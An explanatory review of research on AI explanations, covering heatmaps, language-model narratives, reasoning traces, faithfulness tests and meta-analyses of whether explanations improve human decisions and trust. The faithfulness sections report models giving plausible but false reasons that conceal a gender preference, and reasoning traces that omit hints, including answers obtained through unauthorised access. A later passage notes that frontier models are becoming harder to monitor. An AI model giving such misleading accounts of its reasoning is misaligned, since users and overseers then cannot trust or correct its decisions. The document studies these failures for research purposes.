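The oldest method is a template, a sentence with gaps that a program fills in. From the bank's chart, the program could produce "Your income lowered your score by 25 points and your debt lowered it by 15." Such a sentence gives exactly the same information as the scores, with the same limits, and it sounds mechanical.

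An interface can also produce explanations with a model trained on sentences that people have written. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) did this for photographs of birds. They distinguish introspection, which explains how a network arrived at its answer ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits the answer ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because most users know nothing about filters.

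Their system had a classifier that labeled 84% of the photographs correctly and a separate network that wrote sentences based on the picture and the classifier's label. The writing network was trained on 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with five descriptions written by people. Its training rewarded it for predicting the next word of a human description and for producing sentences from which a third network could name the species without the picture. An ordinary caption for a western grebe, a water bird, might mention a white neck and a black back, which would also fit an albatross. With the second reward, the system produced sentences that mentioned the red eye, which distinguishes the grebe.

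The people who wrote the descriptions were not asked to explain why a bird belonged to its species. The network learned to describe distinctive features when given the species label. Hendricks and colleagues see the label as helpful because it can indicate that a red spot is probably an eye and not an eyebrow. But the label could also mislead the network when the classifier is wrong. Given a photograph of an albatross and the label "western grebe", the network might well mention a red eye because sentences about grebes often do.

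A third way is to use a language model to turn attribution scores into a narrative. *Explingo* (Zytek and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a description of the task, a list of features with their SHAP scores, and an instruction to write a readable explanation. In its example, which explains a predicted house price, the list includes a living area of 2,090 square feet, which added about 16,382 to the price, and a second floor of 983 square feet, which added about 16,217. The language model works only from this list, without access to the model that predicted the price. A second language model then grades the explanation for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

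Fluent text tends to contain more than the list does. A narrative about the loan might say that a low income leaves little room for repayments. The two scores contain no such reason, however sensible it sounds, and the bank's model may have picked up a quite different pattern. *How good is my story?* (2024) calls such additions assumptions. It uses another language model to extract the claims from a narrative, so that a program can check those about the scores against the original table. The program can't check the assumptions, because the table has nothing to compare them with, but readers get both kinds of claim in the same confident prose.

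In the fourth way, which uses no scores, a language model makes the decision and also writes the reasons for it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave GPT-4o facts about a student and told it to decide first whether the student would pass and then to explain the decision briefly. Language models write text in order, so the explanation could depend on the decision but not the other way around.

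Marusich and colleagues asked for the explanations in a neutral, a persuasive and an extremely persuasive style. The decision was the same in all three styles for 55 of 58 students and, in a second task that involved predicting people's incomes, for 56 of 58 people. A developer can therefore set the tone of an explanation largely separately from the decision, and can make it more persuasive without making the AI any more confident or accurate. Marusich and colleagues also displayed the text word by word, with occasional quarter-second pauses, partly to imitate a chatbot and partly to stop participants from skipping it.

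A reasoning trace comes before the answer. Many current language models write out intermediate steps first, and these steps become part of the text from which the model produces its answer. They can therefore influence it, though whether they describe what actually determined it is a separate matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from its representation, the form in which the user sees it. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats:

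- an answer with no steps;
- a plain chain of steps;
- one chain out of several, shown with the share of chains that agreed on the answer;
- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller problems;
- a general solution template filled in for the case.

The researchers kept 27 problems for which all six formats led to the correct answer. For each problem, a person could therefore see the same model's correct answer explained as a numbered plan or as a short chain of steps.

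Some chat products show users a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, ChatGPT showed a model-written summary and kept the full trace hidden. DeepSeek's chatbot displayed the full trace of its R1 model when that came out in January 2025. A summary is easier to read than a full trace, which can be long and repetitive. But a summary can omit the step where the reasoning went wrong, or obscure a passage where the model went back and forth between two answers, and a user looking for errors would want to see those parts.

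In a conversation, users can ask for whatever the first explanation left out. The doctor could type "Why not a harmless mole?" or "Would the label change if the border were smooth?" The reliability of the reply depends on what the chatbot has access to. Suppose the refused applicant asks the bank's chatbot what would happen without the debt. If the chatbot can run the scoring model, it enters a debt of zero and reports a score of 60, enough for the loan. If it has only the bar chart, it may add the 15 points for debt back to the score of 20 and reply, just as fluently, that the score would be 35 and the bank would still refuse.

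## Do explanations describe what the model actually did?

A fluent explanation may still be wrong about the model. Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what produced the output, from its plausibility, or how convincing readers find it.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that is plausible and false. Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. One explanation was that nursing involves problem-solving, a skill listed only for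 Candidate B.

The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been true, the model would still have preferred B, now a man. But it chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time, and one explanation cited the experience that came with her age. Anyone who read just one of these explanations would have found it reasonable. A faithful explanation would have mentioned that the candidate was a woman, which would have alarmed the reader.

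Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each fact in a question, they estimate how far the model's answers shift when that fact changes, and how often the explanations cite it. The shift is an average, over the other values the fact could take, of

sum over answers of P(answer after the change) × ln[P(answer after the change) ÷ P(answer before)].

Swapping the genders gives a shift of 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74), or about 0.42. A fact with no influence would get zero. Faithfulness is the correlation between the shifts and the rates of mention, so the best possible score is 1. Averaged over the two versions of the question, the explanations mentioned gender 0% of the time, age 67% and traits 84%. If changing the ages shifted the answers by 0.05 and changing the traits shifted them by 0.10 (both figures are invented), the correlation would be about −0.95,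 because the explanations never mention gender, the most influential fact.

### Scrambling the network behind a heatmap

The same logic applies to heatmaps, except that the experimenter changes the model instead of the question. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until every layer was random. The randomized network can no longer classify images, so a heatmap that describes what the network learned should change a great deal.

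Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop stayed almost the same. Guided Backprop works backwards through the network as plain gradients do, but sets negative values to zero on the way, which produces crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened version that brought out the cat's stripes, gets its fine detail from Guided Backprop, and it failed too. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the failing maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without any trained model. If the doctor's screen used Guided Grad-CAM, a sharp line along the mole's ragged border might do little more than trace the photograph.

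With integrated gradients, the shape of the bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative contributions changed so much that they no longer correlated with the original ones. A display that showed only the strength of each contribution would hide that change.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on pictures whose labels they had shuffled. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

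Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the pictures made the test unfair. Most contained a single object in the middle. A trained network should respond to that object, but a scrambled one may too because there is little else in the picture, so similar maps don't show that the method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld put two pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backprop then passed the test, marking only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the scrambled one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but they suspect that the test is too weak to help choose between the methods in use.

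The scoring is also flawed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the usual measure of similarity between two maps is close to its minimum when the maps share no pattern, so maps of pure random noise do very well on the test. They also explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure after scrambling. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, whether trained or scrambled, so the lake should stay blank in both maps. Binder and colleagues also tested faithfulness another way, by covering parts of each picture with a blurred copy and checking whether the model's score fell as the map predicted. Guided Backprop clearly did better on this test than plain gradients, even though it had failed the randomization test and they had passed.

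If a heatmap hardly changes when someone randomizes the model's weights, there is still reason to doubt it, at least until it passes the same test on a better-designed task. Passing is much weaker evidence, and a hospital shouldn't take it as proof that a product's heatmaps show what the network used.

### Heatmaps against radiologists' markings

Instead of altering the model, researchers can ask whether its heatmaps point to the right place. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, trained sets of 30 networks to recognise ten findings on chest X-rays and drew heatmaps with seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined each finding. A separate group of radiologists did the same, which showed how closely experts agree with one another. The researchers scored both the heatmaps and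 the second group against the first group's outlines in two ways:

overlap = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside at least one of them

hit rate = X-rays on which the most important point lies inside the radiologists' outline ÷ all X-rays scored

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' on average and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the reason, since each cell covers about 143 by 143 pixels of an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. But for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines better than the second group of radiologists did. Overlap tended to be better when the network was more confident.

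The oddest result was for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, which the network recognised very well. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, it gave the first the higher score about 97% of the time. Yet the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of the X-rays evaluated. Perhaps the network had learned to recognise patients with devices from something else in the picture, in which case a faithful map should miss the device. Or perhaps the network used the device and the map failed to show it. Saporta and colleagues argue that the benchmark can't distinguish a failure of the network from a failure of the map. They call it a nightmare scenario if a hospital rejects a sound model because of a bad map.

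The benchmark measures whether a heatmap marks the spot a radiologist would mark, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A program that found suspicious anatomy without consulting the network could get a perfect score. Saporta and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions, and this holds whether the network or the heatmap method failed.

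### Hints that language models leave out

An experimenter can add a hint to a language model's prompt to influence its answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning before each answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

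The model's reasoning changed to fit the hinted answer. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the run of (A)s, the model connected the phrase with the 18-yard box and called the sentence plausible. With the run of (A)s, it argued that the phrase probably belonged to another sport and chose (A), implausible. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

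Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this design to models that write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For a hint that presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access, which a supervisor would want to know about, the figures were 41% and 19%. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

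These experiments show that the hint influenced the model's answer, because the answer changed when the hint was added. They don't measure how often explanations omit something important in ordinary use, where nobody has inserted a hint and many questions offer no shortcut. The models tested are also old by now.

Recent evidence is mixed, but two papers give reasons for doubt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes an explanation by the same process as it writes an answer, with no record of how it reached that answer, so genuine introspection is unlikely. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) extends the doubt to statements such as "I'm uncertain". When its experiments changed the wording around a task but not the models' working state, the models' reports about themselves still changed.

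*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that other models could, on average, predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. Highly misleading explanations, which led every predicting model to a wrong answer, made up about 7% of the total for frontier models and 15% for small ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were also better at editing a text so that their own classification of it changed. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a feature attribution method to build one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, and trained models on them. The models' own explanations became more faithful,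 with signs that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. However, the training examples can be no more faithful than the attribution method used to build them.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because the tests measure different things. An explanation scores well on a prediction test if it is right about typical questions, while a hint test checks whether it mentions one specific influence. "She has better problem-solving skills" might help someone predict most of a model's hiring decisions and still conceal the model's preference for women. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also warns that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

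Reasoning traces may also cover less of a model's work than they used to. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the same month, describes progress on tools that translate a network's internal activity into text, which offer another source of explanations. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

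### Can users tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

Users could tolerate some unfaithful explanations if they could recognise them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning trace mattered to the model. They took traces that two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3, had written for school arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question asked them to pick the only one of four earlier sentences that had influenced a marked later sentence.

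Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI helped, and people who took longer did no better. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. People scored 37.8% on R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

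One of the questions suggests a milder reading of these figures. The problem was to work out how far James runs in a week, and the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A sensible reader would look for the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began its next sentence differently. The effect was real, but it was on the order in which the model set things out and perhaps not on its reasons for the final answer. Some of the participants' mistakes may therefore matter little to someone who only wants to know why the model answered as it did. Still, the experiment counts against the common assumption that anyone who can read a trace can see how the model used it.

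In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested deliberately false explanations. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who wanted an AI's help with a headline. For some responses, they had instructed the model to write an explanation that misstated its reasons. When participants rated responses separately, as chatbot users normally see them, the type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust. When they compared responses side by side, they ranked the false explanations lower. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody checked that the ordinary explanations were faithful, and participants may have marked the false ones down for irrelevant details.

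Many users also don't realise that a justification for an answer is different from an account of how the system reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT gave supporting details for its answers to factual questions. These details were only justifications, but at least nine participants took them for a somewhat faithful account of how the system had reached its answer. People who knew little about language models were especially likely to make this mistake.

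### Does a useful explanation have to be faithful?

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the user can check it. Suppose the doctor reads on her screen that the mole has an irregular border. She can look at the photograph, and if the border is irregular, she has a medical reason to refer the patient, even if the network never used the border and another program wrote the explanation afterwards.

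There is some experimental evidence that explanations can help people judge a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult exam questions with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. A different model wrote arguments for and against each answer, so the arguments could not be R1's own account of its reasons. People who read them judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answers. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 25 participants. Lim and colleagues take the same view of reasoning traces and judge them by whether they help people find mistakes.

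An explanation can be faithful without being useful. A complete list of a network's weights and calculations would be perfectly faithful, but a doctor couldn't use it. According to Müller's review of saliency maps, automated scores of how well a map matches the model typically diverge from the results of studies in which people use the maps.

The argument for doing without faithfulness holds only if the reader can check the claims and cares only about the current answer. A patient who can't judge the border of a mole has to take the sentence about it as a report of what the system found, and has no basis for trust if it isn't one. The doctor can check the border, but she also needs to know whether to trust the system on the next photograph. Suppose the network relied on a ruler beside the mole, which is a clue because specialists tend to measure the moles that worry them. The sentence about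 the border may be true and the referral correct, yet she will learn to trust a system that could miss a melanoma photographed without a ruler.

Checking the answer also doesn't reveal whether the model had an improper reason for it. Both nursing candidates may have been well qualified, and an employer could have confirmed every skill that GPT-3.5 cited without suspecting that gender had decided the choice. To find that out, the employer needs either a faithful explanation or other evidence about the model. Matton and colleagues got such evidence by swapping the candidates' genders and asking again, which an employer can do without reading any explanation.

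## Does adding an explanation improve people's decisions on average?

An explanation might help a doctor make better decisions even if it doesn't describe what the model did. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning people to see an AI's answers with or without explanations, then comparing how many correct decisions each group makes. Individual experiments disagree, so researchers combine their results in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise results. Haag's 2026 meta-analysis combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a mushroom was edible.

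### The size of the gain

People whose AI explained its answers did much better than people who had no AI. The difference was 0.52 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.76. But that comparison gives the explanations credit for everything the AI's answers contributed. When Haag compared people who saw answers and explanations with people who saw an AI's answers alone, the difference shrank to 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). The unit is

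effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from one another. If it is ten percentage points, which is roughly right for many of these experiments, an effect of 0.52 means about five more correct decisions in every hundred, and an effect of 0.09 means slightly less than one. The effect can also be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen person who had explanations scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. That chance is 50% if explanations make no difference. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, it is about 52.5% for an effect of 0.09 and about 64% for an effect of 0.52.

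The results behind this average vary. In an experiment on online comments, AI help slightly lowered accuracy with or without explanations, and the explanations made people miss more toxic comments. In a lending game, explanations sometimes led people to follow wrong predictions. In a mushroom-picking task, explanations clearly improved decisions, and similar examples worked best. Such contrasts seem uncommon, though. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons, the average barely changed (0.10), but the share of variation not explained by chance fell from 50% to 15%. Removing outliers always makes results look more uniform, but a drop this large suggests that most of the experiments are consistent with one small effect.

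### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also rated how far flaws in each study's design or reporting might have distorted its result. Some articles did not explain how the experimenters assigned people to groups, and some experimenters excluded participants after assigning them. If people who find an explanation confusing start clicking carelessly, and the experimenter removes careless participants, the group with explanations loses its worst performers and the explanations look better than they are.

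| Studies included | Gain over AI without explanations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Haag calls the 0.11 statistically significant (p = 0.02), which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. The 0.28 comes from only four studies, and the trend doesn't appear in the comparison with people who had no AI, where the low-risk studies reported the larger gains. Still, the differences between the three risk levels are bigger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.02), and without the high-risk studies the overall gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average gain in a well-run experiment of this kind is probably closer to 0.05 than to 0.09, and it may be zero.

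A direct test found no significant difference between the types of explanation (p = 0.49). The gain was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain for feature attribution differs significantly from zero, but the other types may help as much, since their intervals (−0.14 to 0.27 for similar examples and −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals) both include 0.11. Haag suspects that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type.

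### What the meta-analysis excludes

Haag had to narrow the meta-analysis to make the studies comparable. It does not cover rankings or numerical estimates, such as the price of a flat. It also excludes experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in the first round could affect the second. It excludes experiments that showed explanations only after each decision, so it doesn't show whether people learn from explanations and later do better without them. Finally, it excludes experiments that asked people to guess the AI's answer, because Buçinca and colleagues showed in their experiment with meals that this task can give misleading results.

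Haag searched for studies of feature attribution, counterfactuals and similar examples, so the result provides little evidence about the paragraphs of argument that language models now write for their users. Haag also could not test whether explanations help more when the AI is more accurate or the explanation more valid, because most of the studies did not report the necessary figures or were too similar to one another.

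The only outcome measured is accuracy, so an explanation that let a doctor reach the same decision in half the time would show no benefit. An effect near zero could also mean that explanations improved decisions when the AI's advice was right but worsened them by a similar amount when it was wrong.

### How the early optimism faded

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined the studies that had convinced many researchers of the value of explanations. In each one, people with an AI that explained itself did better than people alone, but worse than the AI alone.

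| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 74.6% correct | 87.0% correct |
| Guessing whether a person's income is high | 65% correct | 73% correct | 75% correct |
| Judging the fat in a meal | 46% correct | 74% correct | 75% correct |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $232,000 average error | $200,000 average error |

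Someone who knew nothing about hotel reviews could have scored 87% by always agreeing with the AI, so these gains are not evidence that explanations helped people judge its advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. They ran experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were usually highlighted words, and for the logic questions, they were arguments written by human experts. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others also covered its second choice. An adaptive version explained the second choice only when the AI was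 unsure.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), who pooled this experiment with others in an early meta-analysis, list the average accuracy of each group:

| What people saw | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82.0% | 87.5% | 58.0% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 89.0% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| The same, with reasons for the answer | 88.0% | 92.0% | 68.5% |
| The same, with reasons for the top two answers | 87.5% | 91.0% | 68.0% |
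| The same, with adaptive explanations | 88.0% | 92.0% | 70.0% |

(For the reviews, the last row gives the version with highlights chosen by the AI.)

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, showing people the AI's answer and confidence raised their accuracy by between 3 and 11.5 points. Adding explanations changed it by at most 1.5 points in either direction. People and AI together did better than either alone in every condition, a rare result called complementary performance, but explanations did not increase this advantage. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

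The comparison group in Bansal's experiment arguably had an unusual amount of help, because it saw a confidence figure with the AI's answers. Such a figure already helps people spot doubtful answers, so an explanation has less to add. The experiment therefore shows that explanations added nothing detectable to a confidence figure, but not what they would have added to a bare answer. Meta-analysts disagree about whether a confidence figure is itself an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues count it as one, while Haag counts it as part of the AI help that people get without explanations.

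An earlier paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), showed 3,800 people models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but no better at following them when doing so would have helped. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

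This result suggests that an explanation can have little effect even when it is faithful to the model. A heatmap might fail to help because it misrepresents the network, but the people in this study saw how the model actually worked.

### The estimate as studies accumulated

Schemmer and colleagues found 393 articles on the subject by February 2022, but only nine met all their conditions. From 11 comparisons between AI help with and without explanations, they estimated that explanations produced a gain of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The best result, 1.36, came from a diabetes task in which 15 people saw similar examples and eight did not. The worst, −0.55, came from a task about whether defendants would reoffend, in which people scored 60.0% with explanatory rules and 63.9% without.

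Small experiments are bound to produce such scattered results. An experimenter would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09. No group in those 11 comparisons had more than 160. A large benefit or harm in a single experiment is therefore weak evidence about explanations in general.

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) is a similar analysis of 14 articles, published two years before the larger one.

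| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explanations and AI against no AI | Explanations and AI against AI without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimate hardly changed while the number of articles tripled. It became statistically significant in 2026 because the confidence interval narrowed. The three analyses share some of their experiments, so they don't confirm one another independently. The link between lower study quality and larger gains already appeared in 2024, when studies at high risk of bias showed a gain of 0.38 and those at low risk showed 0.07.

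### People and AI against the better of the two

Even if explanations improve people's decisions, people working with an AI might still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone, across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, although it beat people alone by 0.64. Results did not differ significantly between experiments in which the AI explained itself and those in which it didn't. This evidence points in the same direction as Haag's but is weaker, because experiments with and without explanations may differ in many other ways.

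The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. They advise researchers to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

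A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 420 papers and covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. As in their earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). But this time the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

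This finding again comes from comparing different experiments, and the baseline is people without any AI. It could mean that explanations from language models are more useful than heatmaps and bar charts. But if the AI systems that gave explanations also gave better answers or did easier tasks, the same pattern would appear even if nobody read the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and say that it doesn't establish a cause. To test whether the explanations themselves help, an experiment would have to give some people the same answers without them.

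### Do explanations raise reported trust?

Explanations have a clearer effect on what people say about an AI than on the decisions they make with it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found that people tended to trust AI systems more if they were more explainable. The correlation was statistically significant but moderate, and Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability is not the main source of trust.

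Several experiments also found higher reported trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants trusted an AI code reviewer more when it attached full explanations to specific changes than when it gave none. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations raised both people's trust and their sense of understanding, and those who felt they understood more also tended to trust more. But people can be wrong about how well they understand, as Schuff and colleagues found with their questionnaire on predictability.

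Explanations can raise reported trust considerably even when people have no evidence that the decision was good. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports that researchers at two Dublin universities asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. With an explanation, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

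The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. People have good reason to value that, but it doesn't affect whether the ruling was correct. If the ruling was wrong, an explanation that discourages an appeal does harm. Unlike the doctor, the participants were judging a decision about themselves rather than making one.

### When reported trust and decisions part ways

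Explanations can affect trust and accuracy differently. Haag describes an experiment by Wang and Ding (2024) in which people predicted whether a product would sell more than 10,000 units. Explanations made them more accurate and more likely to agree with the AI, but did not raise their reported trust. Explanations also improved the decisions of visitors to a public art festival who judged mushrooms with an AI's help, without changing their trust. In a third experiment, on reoffending and credit ratings, explanations raised trust and made the AI seem fairer, but only some methods of generating them improved accuracy. A developer who tested only trust would have dropped the helpful explanations in the first two cases and might have kept some that did not improve accuracy in the third.

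*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether counterfactuals raise trust, and that critics consider questionnaires unreliable. Some researchers therefore measure trust by what people do. The paper's experiment compared counterfactuals that named a single value with ones that gave a range of values. Only the ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key facts about the case. Relying on the AI more improves decisions only if the extra advice people follow is right.

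In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined how trust might lead people into errors. They gave 200 people a price classification task with help from an AI and showed some of them which features had influenced its answer. They then looked at cases where people dropped a correct first judgment in favor of a wrong answer from the AI. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more of these mistakes. They found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own errors by following good advice. They randomly assigned the explanations but not the trust or sense of responsibility, so the experiment can't prove that those attitudes caused the mistakes.

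## Do heatmaps help people judge images and spot model errors?

Averaging results across many kinds of explanation and task can hide a kind of explanation that works well. Heatmaps on images are a good candidate because people can compare one with the picture at a glance. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps from 52 publications between 2016 and 2024. The review includes only studies that used real neural networks and measured how well people performed a task, not just what they thought of the heatmaps.

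In 47 of the 68 studies, researchers compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found that heatmaps made people perform worse. The numbers add up to more than 47 because heatmaps could help in one part of a study and make no difference in another. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis.

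The results depended heavily on the task. Müller distinguishes tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding out whether it relies on something irrelevant, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird or looking for a tumour. In tasks about the AI, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, they helped less often, and mostly when the AI was right. This makes sense because an auditor needs to notice a fault in the model, and red over the background reveals one. Someone naming a bird needs to find the feature that identifies it, and the heatmap is more likely to be red there when the AI's answer is correct. End users such as the doctor usually have a task about the image. If the pattern holds, heatmaps help them least when the AI is wrong, which is when they most need help.

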